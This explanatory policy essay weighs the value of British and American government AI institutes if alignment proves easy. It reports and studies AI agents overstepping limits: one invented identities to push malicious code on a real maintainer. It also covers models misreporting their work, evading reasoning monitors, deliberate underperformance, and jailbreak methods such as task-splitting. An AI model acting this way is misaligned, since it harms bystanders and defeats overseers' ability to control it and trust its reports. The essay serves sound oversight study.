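# What government AI expertise is worth if alignment proves easy

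## What would easy alignment mean, and what is state technical capacity?

Since 2023 the British and American governments have employed scientists and engineers to test and study advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one, part of the federal measurement agency, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Their staff test AI models for dangerous capabilities, often before public release, and report to the rest of government. Part of the case for funding these institutes is the worry that AI systems may not be aligned, meaning that they may not pursue what their developers and legitimate users intend. Misalignment could go unnoticed, and a government that relied on the developers' word would have no way to check for it.

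Worries about misalignment may prove unfounded. Alignment is easy if ordinary training keeps producing aligned models even as they become very capable, without a special research breakthrough. Nobody has shown that this is the case, and it is hard to say how a government could tell. But assuming it helps separate the reasons for state expertise that depend on AI being misaligned from those that don't. The institutes' own research programmes include work motivated by both.

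### Obedience without goodness

*Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, describes two conditions for success. First, the model follows both the letter and the intent of the principles, regulations and instructions it receives, and extends that intent sensibly to situations nobody foresaw. Second, people can question the model, read its written reasoning or examine its internal workings, and get a true account of what it did and why, in as much detail as they want. An obedient model therefore follows the intent of whoever is entitled to instruct it and reports truthfully on what it did, whether or not the instruction is good.

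The last clause matters most. Barak treats intelligence and obedience as independent, so a system could work out fusion power and still have no aim except to do what the people instructing it want. He does not require it to love humanity or to be incapable of carrying out a harmful order. He believes developers can build such systems, but he does not defend that belief in the essay.

He also expects alignment to be approximate rather than proven. He compares it with cryptography, where a longer key cuts an attacker's chance of success exponentially, but engineers still struggle with software bugs and with defining a secure system. Nobody yet knows how fast the reliability of alignment improves as developers use more computing power for training and testing. An obedient model can also make mistakes, such as misreading a patient's chart when trying to give the right dose.

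The phrase "alignment by default" often refers to a stronger claim. In its boldest form, the claim is that advanced intelligence brings good aims with it, so a very capable system would recognise what is right and act on it. If that were true, a model would refuse to help poison a reservoir no matter who asked, and much AI-enabled crime and abuse of power would disappear along with misalignment. Mistakes and effects on jobs would remain, and a machine that had correctly worked out what is good might still act on it in ways that few people would accept. The evidence for the boldest form is thin, because it requires a tight link between intelligence and values that nobody has demonstrated.

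More modest versions of the easy-alignment view hold that misaligned systems are possible, but that customers will not buy them, or that customers, conscientious employees and existing law will together keep them off the market. This is plausible for failures a buyer can see, but less plausible for harms that are rare, slow or spread over people who bought nothing. Barak himself doubts that market pressure alone will produce enough investment in safety. Even if the incentives work perfectly, they remove only the faults that customers dislike, so they would not stop a model from writing a working computer virus for a customer who wants one.

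Obedient AI is therefore the fairer assumption for judging state expertise. It includes everything that sceptics of misalignment claim about the machines, but not the further claim that the people using them will behave well.

### Whose orders?

The description "obedient" is incomplete unless it says whom the model obeys. Suppose a model that can find ways to break into the software that runs a power grid is told to find one. If it puts its developer's orders first, the country's safety depends on a few executives, who could keep that skill for their own use. If it puts the paying customer's orders first, it will give the same list of faults to a grid operator who wants to repair them and to an extortionist with a stolen credit card. If it puts the government's orders first, it would not help the extortionist, but officials could turn it against a neighbouring country or their own citizens.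 If it obeys anyone who has a copy of its weights (the numerical parameters that make it up), nobody can call it back once the weights have been leaked or published.

The model is perfectly aligned in all four cases. Real systems will answer to several of these parties in some order of priority, and choosing that order is as much a political decision as a technical one. For models used by government, Barak suggests a rule book that puts the constitution and other laws above any official's instruction.

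Barak is particularly worried about governments using obedient AI. Some catastrophes were averted, and some abuses exposed, because a subordinate disobeyed. His examples include Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer associated with refusing to set off a nuclear strike, and Edward Snowden, who leaked evidence of surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Barak does not expect governments to deploy machines that would disobey in this way. He concludes that society would do better to develop AI, and its understanding of AI, in the commercial sector first. This is an argument against some kinds of state capacity, because a government skilled at using obedient models is also better equipped to misuse them. The argument applies less to a state that only tests models, although the same staff can often both test and use them.

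Barak also doesn't assume that every AI system will obey someone responsible. He thinks society can cope with the exceptions if the great majority of the computing power that runs AI serves responsible people and if somebody gives defenders an advantage over attackers. Good training methods don't guarantee either condition. Securing hospitals and water systems before attackers reach them takes money and coordination, and governments already supply some of both.

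### Known and unverified easy alignment

Even if alignment is easy, a government could have quite different uses for experts depending on whether it knows this. Easy alignment is known if the government has good grounds to believe that alignment is easy, and unverified if its models are just as obedient but it cannot yet be sure that they are.

The difference matters because the evidence may look the same either way. In a comment on Barak's essay, one reader objected that very capable systems might pass a developer's alignment checks while holding different long-term aims, and that conclusive proof might come too late. Barak replied that he counts such faking as part of an "uncanny valley", his term for a state in which alignment is good enough for companies to release a model but fails in ways they discover only afterwards. He fears that partial success more than outright failure. If alignment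 is easy, no models are in this state, but a minister cannot tell that from good test results.

If alignment is known to be easy, tests for hidden aims are worth nothing. If it is easy but unverified, the tests still prevent no harm from hidden aims, because there is none to prevent, and they are useful only if they change decisions. For example, a health ministry might hold back a useful diagnostic model for two years for fear that it would deceive doctors. A state team that could show the fear was groundless would save those two years. This benefit shrinks as confidence in alignment grows, and there is no benefit if the ministry would have gone ahead anyway.

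Other work keeps its value in both cases, such as measuring how much a model helps an amateur attack a power grid, because the result does not depend on whether anyone has verified the model's loyalty. Accident investigation falls in between, because investigators have to spend time ruling out hidden aims as a cause unless they already know the model is aligned.

### The British and American institutes

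The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small government team formed in mid-2023. Rishi Sunak's government made the team permanent as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November that year, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The United States announced its own institute during the same international summit at Bletchley Park, as the IET's *UK and US launch AI safety institutes* reported. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the UK's science and technology ministry, DSIT, defined the British institute's mission broadly, as to "minimise surprise" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. Such surprises can come from criminals or foreign armies as well as from misaligned AI.

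In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better fitted the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science ministry and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. AISI's mission is now to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it says it also develops and tests ways to reduce those risks.

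The AI Security Institute lists seven examples of its research areas. Two of them, alignment and the control of systems that may be misaligned, would lose most of their purpose if alignment were known to be easy. A third, autonomy, would lose part of its purpose, since it covers both the ability of AI systems to evade human control and their skill at AI research. Cyber misuse, safeguards against misuse, AI's influence on people's opinions and the resilience of society would all keep their purpose. The list doesn't show how staff divide their time, so this count gives only a rough idea of how much of the institute's work presupposes misalignment.

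The American institute's name has changed more. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers exactly the same technologies as the old one. By 12 October news reports were using a third name for the institute, CAISSI.

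The mandate has hardly moved since 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the same six tasks that Lutnick announced. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the measurement agency that houses the center.) CAISSI's staff are to:

- help industry to write voluntary standards and improve security;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks and biological or chemical weapons;
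- compare American systems with those of adversaries;
- look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- coordinate testing with the military, the intelligence agencies and other departments;
- oppose, abroad, regulation that the administration considers burdensome.

Misalignment is not among them. The closest item is the search for backdoors, but a backdoor is a fault that somebody planted on purpose, so a model that contains one may be doing what its maker intended. On paper, at least, the American center would lose very little of its mandate if alignment proved easy.

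### What a government needs in order to know

State technical capacity means the staff, computing power, model access, security clearances and legal powers that let a government understand AI systems without relying on their makers. This capacity also exists outside AI institutes. A tax office that can judge a supplier's chatbot has some of it. When the British taskforce became an institute in 2023, the job of finding new uses for AI in public services stayed in the ministry (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*).

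Skilled staff take longer to build up than any other part of state technical capacity. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, and its senior scientists have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Such people can easily leave. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, warned after the July 2026 changes that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. Computing power is easier to buy, and AISI has priority access to public machines worth more than £1.5 billion. A government with its own hardware can run any open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) as often as it likes, without telling the developer what it is looking for.

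The state needs a company's cooperation to test models the company has not released. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI, and said it had done more than 40 evaluations so far, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. The agreements also allow for tests in classified settings. Clearances matter because an evaluator who cannot read the secret literature on a nerve agent may be unable to tell whether a model's recipe for it would work.

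Legal powers are the weakest part of state technical capacity. AISI lists pre-release access and the backing of the prime minister's office among its resources, but no power to demand a model. American companies have cooperated by choice since the Biden administration, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The White House framework for testing the most advanced models, completed in August 2026, is also voluntary, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

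Easy alignment does not fix this weakness. An obedient model reports truthfully to whoever is entitled to instruct it, and for a company's model that is the company. Its executives may have a complete and honest account of what the model can do and still withhold part of it from a minister for commercial reasons, which training the model does not remove.

### A counterfactual test

One way to sort the functions of state expertise is to ask what would be lost if a given function ended and there were no misalignment risk. This means the loss that remains after everyone else has adjusted. If a company, a university or another agency would have done the same work as well and as soon, the public body's work has no counterfactual value, however useful it is. If others would have done it later, in secret, or with a stake in the answer, its value is the difference that the delay, secrecy or conflict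 of interest would have made.

The question has a use even for a government that doubts the premise. Let p be the probability that alignment is easy, E the value of a function in that case, H its value if alignment is hard, and C its cost. The function is worth paying for when

p × E + (1 − p) × H > C.

If E exceeds C and H is at least as large as E, the function is worth funding at every value of p, so officials need not settle the dispute about alignment first. If E is less than C but H exceeds C, the function is worth funding only while p is below (H − C) / (H − E), and its supporters must argue that alignment is likely enough to be hard. Nobody can put reliable figures on these letters for most of what AISI or CAISI does, but the inequality still shows which disagreements matter to a budget.

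These functions are hard to separate because they share people and machines. The engineer who builds tests for deception may also build the tests for cyber-attacks, on the same computers and under the same agreement with a developer. Ending the deception testing would then save less money than it appears to cost, and might drive away someone who joined the government to do it.

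## How could a government tell that alignment is easy?

A government cannot observe alignment directly, so it has to infer it from how a model behaves, mostly in tests. Passing a test is evidence of alignment only to the extent that a misaligned model would have been likely to fail it.

### Why good behaviour in tests is weak evidence

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested will pass, and the tester will learn nothing about how it behaves the rest of the time. Hiding a test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described placing an AI agent (a model that works through a task on its own, using software tools) in a sealed-off computing environment and trying to conceal from the agent where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it.

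A model that suspects it is being tested does not always mention it, either. The website Failure First gives a rate of about 29% for unspoken evaluation awareness in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, citing the model's system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in late 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. An aligned model may also notice a test and behave as it always does, and a tester who sees only the test cannot distinguish it from a model that behaves well only because it noticed.

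Tests also sample few situations. If a tester runs n independent trials and sees no bad behaviour, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. So 300 clean runs are compatible with one failure in a hundred, which would mean 10,000 failures a day for a model that handles a million such tasks a day. Even that bound holds only for tasks like those tested. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use the model widely as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only during the internal use that followed, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out.

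Developers benefit when tests find no problems, and they can get that result without lying. They choose which tests to run and which results to publish, and they can train a model on situations that resemble the test. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test with similar temptations. GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its permitted target, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its safeguards, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*. Transformer reported that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the break-in, was not encouraged that specific kinds of misbehaviour had fallen from a high rate to about zero. Either better alignment or a fix for only those kinds of misbehaviour would produce such a drop. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing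 no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much these weaknesses matter. Suppose a minister is 70% confident that alignment is easy. Her country's AI institute runs an independent test, which comes out clean 95% of the time if alignment is easy and 40% of the time if it is not. By Bayes' rule, a clean result should raise her confidence to

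(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40) = 0.665 / 0.785 ≈ 85%.

Now suppose she has only the developer's own report, which comes out clean 98% of the time if alignment is easy and 70% of the time if it is not. A clean report raises her confidence to

(0.70 × 0.98) / (0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.70) = 0.686 / 0.896 ≈ 77%.

The strength of each result depends on the ratio between its two rates.

| | Clean if alignment is easy | Clean if it is not | Ratio | Confidence after a clean result | Confidence after a bad result |
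|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State test | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 85% | 16% |
| Developer's report | 98% | 70% | 1.4 | 77% | 13% |

The eight-point difference between 85% and 77% is worth paying for only if it changes a decision. If the minister needs 80% confidence before she lets hospitals use a model with less human checking, a good result from the state's test would be enough, but one from the developer would not. If she needs only 75%, either would be enough, and if she needs 90%, neither would. A bad result is slightly more alarming when it comes from the developer, because the developer rarely reports one.

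The state's test loses its advantage if misaligned models pass it 68% of the time instead of 40%, since 0.95 / 0.68 is also about 1.4. Evaluation awareness alone could raise their pass rate that much. An institute that reran the developer's tests on a model version the developer had picked might do no better.

The minister would usually have the developer's report already, so she should ask what the state's test adds. If the two tests make independent errors, two clean results raise her confidence to about 89%. If the state's test misses exactly the same misaligned models as the developer's, it adds nothing and her confidence stays at 77%.

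Repeating a test can't rule out that the model recognises it as a test. Suppose an official starts out 70% confident that alignment is easy, and that in a fifth of the cases where it is hard, the model recognises every test and passes it. Then no number of clean results can raise her confidence above 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20), or about 92%.

### What state testers found in 2026

AISI made its most important alignment finding of the year while testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. In July it ran seven models against two simulated computer networks, for 122 runs in all. To see the models' full ability, it gave them internet access and switched off some of the developers' filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in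 a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press one of the project's maintainers into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The rates differed widely between models. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same figure for Mythos 5. The other five models never went out of bounds, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model with Mythos 5's failure rate would stay in bounds for nine runs about one time in eight.

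AISI's choices contributed to what happened. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, and AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not say how often models would do this elsewhere, or how far Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real.

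In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took up that last question for AISI by recreating the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers then edited the model's summary of its own work to state that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

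Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning shows that it believes it is in a simulation. Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from good behaviour much more than the evidence from bad behaviour, because a model that behaves badly may be using the belief "this is only a test" as a rationalisation.

In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the July record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, and three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason, which could be improved training or awareness of being in a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).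 Two expert teams with access to the models and the records could not agree on whether the improvement was real, and a minister would need to know that to tell that alignment was easy.

In September AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release, this time entirely in simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, with its cyber filters off, the model completed an unsanctioned attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so, but AISI ran fewer tests on it. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed parts of the environment were in scope, and Astra still occasionally attacked. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as permission.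 AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of these results.

OpenAI had reported the opposite in its safety overview, which said its alignment evaluations showed that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Astra also set off about half as many warnings of serious misalignment in a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks, Finance.ua reported. Both sets of results can be correct, since Astra may behave better than Sol on most tasks and worse on hard hacking problems. But a minister who had read only OpenAI's figures would have had no reason to suspect the exception. This disagreement is the best evidence published in 2026 that a state's test can add to a developer's report.

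### Is current misalignment bounded?

None of this shows that models have secret plans of their own. Barak, who has posts at both OpenAI and Harvard, argued in July 2026 that they do not. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026) calls the misalignment of current models "bounded". When a model fails at a task, he argues, the failure is related to the task. The model may follow the letter of an instruction but miss its point, or break rules the user obviously cared about to finish the task. It usually doesn't pretend to do the task while working towards an unrelated goal.

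If he is right, verification becomes much easier, because AI systems can check one another. Suppose each of three monitors independently misses one violation in five. Fewer than one violation in a hundred would get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If the monitors shared a hidden goal and covered for the model they were watching, adding more of them would not help. Bounded misalignment also means that testers can use strong monitors without fearing that they will scheme.

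Barak's evidence is that models can already carry out long plans, such as a mathematical proof whose summarised reasoning ran to 125 pages, without showing signs of scheming. One objection is that they scheme too well for anyone to notice. He replies that developers should monitor models throughout training to catch scheming while the models are still bad at hiding it. That is sensible, but normally only the developer has access to a model throughout training. In a footnote, he adds that he has not precisely defined bounded misalignment or justified the claim that it is the dominant kind, and that he does not claim it will last as models improve.

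The July incident fits his description well. AISI concluded that the agent acted as it did to complete its task. One agent even left public messages offering to collaborate with others, but the offer was to help with the challenge AISI had set. The invalid justifications are harder to reconcile with cheap monitoring, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept them.

According to AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic has described its own model, Mythos Preview, in similar terms, calling it "goal-directed but insufficiently obedient" and rejecting the word "scheming". The failure rates in the system card were often low. On one test of destructive behaviour, Mythos Preview had a failure rate of 0.8%, compared with 8.2% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to Failure First's summary. AISTR's analysis warns against reading too much into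 such averages, because a more capable model with more freedom can fail less often but do more damage when it does.

A model that deceives strangers to finish an exercise is misaligned, even if its misalignment is bounded, because it is not doing what its users intend. Alignment could still prove easy if ordinary training steadily removes such failures, and Barak comes close to predicting this. He expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink as models improve, and thinks investment and good execution can make it shrink without new discoveries.

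GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against that prediction. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It was also better at seeing difficult tasks through. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it remained hard to balance this persistence against staying within permitted limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. If training models to be persistent makes them worse at staying within limits, misalignment will not shrink by itself as models become more useful.

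Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* explains that OpenAI kept the underlying model and planned to fix the behaviour with further reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for acting correctly. This is ordinary training, so lasting success would be evidence that alignment is easy. Results for the next Astra release, GPT-6.2 Astra, were mixed. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

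The shelving also counts in favour of developers' self-reports. OpenAI found the problem itself and gave up a planned product launch because of it, so its tests can produce bad results and its managers do sometimes act on them. A minister could reasonably lower the 70% in the worked example, but not far on the basis of one case, because she doesn't know how many other bad results companies have kept to themselves.

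### What a state evaluator adds

Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also test models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, and companies could test one another's models. Government testing therefore adds less than it would if no one else did this work.

In July, private evaluators would probably have found something similar without AISI. On the day AISI disclosed its incident, another independent tester disclosed cases of Anthropic and OpenAI models attacking outside systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI also said it intended to have METR review the incident in AISI's own test, so a private group would be checking the state. That seems wise, because the test had exposed members of the public to the agents.

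Access is AISI's clearest advantage, though not a secure one. Developers let it switch off their filters, and it has attacked leading companies' internal monitoring systems to find their weaknesses, which few companies would invite a competitor to do. But it gets this access through voluntary agreements, as any private tester must, and METR could do much of the same work on the same terms. Both see far less than a developer can. AISI's July finding rested on 122 transcripts, whereas Anthropic had its model Claude review 9.2 million when it searched its own records after some earlier incidents.

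Security clearances add little to most of this work, because testing for deception seldom requires state secrets. They matter when models run inside classified systems. Barak expects strong pressure to give users of those systems versions that refuse less, and an evaluator without clearance could not examine those versions where they run. Governments can also clear private contractors, so the advantage of using government evaluators is partly convenience.

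Independent funding matters to the extent that it changes what a tester looks for and publishes. An evaluator that depends on contracts from developers has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. A rival company has a reason to expose a developer's failures, unless the two have agreed to go easy on each other. A tax-funded institute doesn't need developers' money, but it does need their cooperation, and its ministers may be seeking investment from the same companies.

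The state's test is therefore most valuable when no other outsider has comparable access, and it becomes less valuable as competent private testers gain that access. The September result suggests that developers' own testing still leaves gaps, but it doesn't show that only a government could have found this particular gap.

### When could the testing stop?

A long run of tests that find no harmful behaviour would not be enough by itself, because every substantial advance in capability partly reopens the question of whether alignment is easy. In December 2025 AISI reported that none of the models it had tested showed harmful spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. About seven months later, AISI had the Mythos 5 incident.

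Better evidence would come from tests with a known detection rate. In an auditing game, one team builds models with hidden problems and another team tries to find them. AISI has used such a game to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. If evaluators regularly caught 95% of planted cases, and naturally misaligned models were no harder to catch, a clean result would raise the minister's confidence from 70% to about 98%. The second condition is hard to check because nobody has a confirmed collection of naturally scheming models to test.

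The results would also have to hold outside the laboratory. Models would need to behave the same whether or not they suspected a test, and records of real use would have to show no serious kind of failure that the tests had missed. AISI considers it an urgent and unsolved technical problem to detect failures that no earlier model has shown. Until evaluators make progress on it, a government can verify that models no longer make known mistakes, but it has much less basis for ruling out new kinds of failure.

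Certainty is not required, however. Let p again be the probability that alignment is easy, and keep the state test from the worked example, which catches 60% of misaligned models and raises a false alarm over 5% of aligned ones. Suppose that catching a misaligned model prevents £1 billion of harm, a false alarm costs £50 million in delay, and a round of testing costs £5 million. In millions of pounds, testing is worthwhile while

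(1 − p) × 0.60 × 1,000 − p × 0.05 × 50 > 5,

which holds until p reaches about 98.8%. If the harm prevented is only £100 million, testing stops being worthwhile at 88%. Two officials who agree completely about the evidence could therefore disagree about closing the programme, because they differ over how much damage a misaligned model would do.

A government could reduce its testing well before it stopped testing altogether. If it were 95% confident that alignment is easy, it might drop its routine deception tests of small updates and keep a few people to examine each new generation of models, with enough access to resume the routine tests if a model misbehaved.

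## What does misuse testing add when models obey?

Misuse is harm that a person does with an AI system that follows their instructions. Easy alignment would make some misuse harder and some easier. If training reliably makes a model do what its developer intends, the developer can train it to refuse to help make a nerve agent, and it will keep refusing. But a reliable model is also more useful to anyone who controls it. A criminal gang with its own copy would have an assistant that carried out long tasks as instructed and reported its mistakes.

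Users can most easily get control of a model when its weights are open. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor conversations, ban accounts and repair weaknesses. Once it publishes the weights it can do almost none of this, as the AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* explains, and users can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Easy alignment does not help here, because if ordinary training reliably gives a model the behaviour its developer wants, it will also give the model the behaviour that a criminal with a copy wants.

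Closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, would still have weaknesses too. A model can refuse only what it recognises as harmful, and being obedient doesn't help it tell why a user wants to grow a virus or scan a network for faults. An attacker can lie about the purpose or split a forbidden job into harmless-looking pieces. Some jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) might stop working if models understood their developers' wishes better, but these two would probably still work.

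Safeguards also have not improved automatically as models became more capable. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 systems, found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. The effort each company put into its defences seemed to matter much more.

### How far behind are open models?

A closed model's safeguards protect the public only until a comparable open-weight model appears. To estimate how long that takes for hacking skills, AISI gave two open models the same tests as earlier closed models and looked for the closed models that did about equally well. It used 70 short tasks and a cyber range, which is a simulated network for practising attacks. The range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to conquer, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.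 The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives these results:

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it roughly matched | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber range | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
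| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber range | None (it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

AISI estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's result on the range falls outside that estimate, but AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few. The open models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

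The estimate does not show whether open models will catch up as quickly with the closed models of April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains AISI had seen. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave an early indication in July. It reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a separate test on 41 real flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average.

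Kimi K3 did complete the range once in ten attempts, though, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, and at a rate of one in ten, ten independent attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). That figure overstates the danger to a well-run company, because the range has no defenders who might notice the first failure and block later attempts, it was deliberately built with a path to the end, and the attacker starts with network access.

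### How a state tests for misuse

A misuse evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, what they can already do and where they get stuck. Suppose N people a year attempt some attack, an AI model raises each one's chance of success from p₀ to p₁, and each success causes harm L. The model's expected extra harm is then

N × (p₁ − p₀) × L.

If there are 200 attempts a year, each success does £50 million of harm, and the chance of success rises from 1% to 3%, the extra harm is £200 million a year. With only five attempts, it is £5 million. Experiments can estimate the rise in the chance of success. A company can guess at the number of attempts from public sources, but intelligence agencies may know which groups are trying and at which step others failed. Two governments could therefore reasonably respond differently to the same test result.

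The evaluators then need a version of the model that does not refuse, which the developer can supply. If the developer doesn't, they can break the safeguards themselves. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has found jailbreaks in every system it has tested that work across many kinds of harmful request, and the answers it gets are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But jailbreaking takes expert time, and AISI often cannot retrain closed models, so it may underestimate what a determined attacker could get out of them.

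With such a version, evaluators can run capability tests, which measure the model's skill at the steps where the attackers get stuck. AISI has written more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry. Experts, most of them with PhDs, score 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and the best models do up to 60% better than the experts. AISI also has models write laboratory protocols, or step-by-step instructions, which other AI models mark out of ten. A score below five means an essential component is missing. AISI has checked only some of the protocols in a laboratory.

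A company can do most of this alone, and for hacking it can use public tests, such as Carnegie Mellon University's test with the Chrome flaws. Weapons misuse is harder to test, because the correct answers may be secret.

Easy alignment would make capability tests more trustworthy, because an obedient model would not choose on its own to underperform. This benefit may be small at present, since AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its tests and found no cases of models reasoning about deliberate underperformance. But models can also underperform when someone instructs them to, and a developer that wanted to hide a capability from a government could do so more dependably with an obedient model. Tests can also understate the ability of a model that is trying its best. When AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave to one model, the model's success rate on hacking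 tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

Unlike a capability test, which measures the model itself, a human uplift study measures how much an AI system improves people's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they already had. Researchers randomly assign some volunteers to use a model and others to use only the internet, then compare how many in each group succeed. A company or university can run such a study with a harmless substitute for a dangerous organism, but people with access to secret threat information can better judge whether the task and the volunteers resemble the real danger.

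For the safeguard test, the evaluators restore the normal protections and pose as attackers. AISI tested how well two models released six months apart resisted requests about biological weapons. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first with a publicly known trick, but more than seven hours to devise a new jailbreak for the second. Companies do similar work in-house. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Google DeepMind uses both automated attacks and specialist teams, and that Anthropic warned in November 2026 that single-question tests can miss a user who gradually changes the context of a conversation. But an outside evaluator can compare companies. AISI found that some recent models gave way to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took experts many hours to break.

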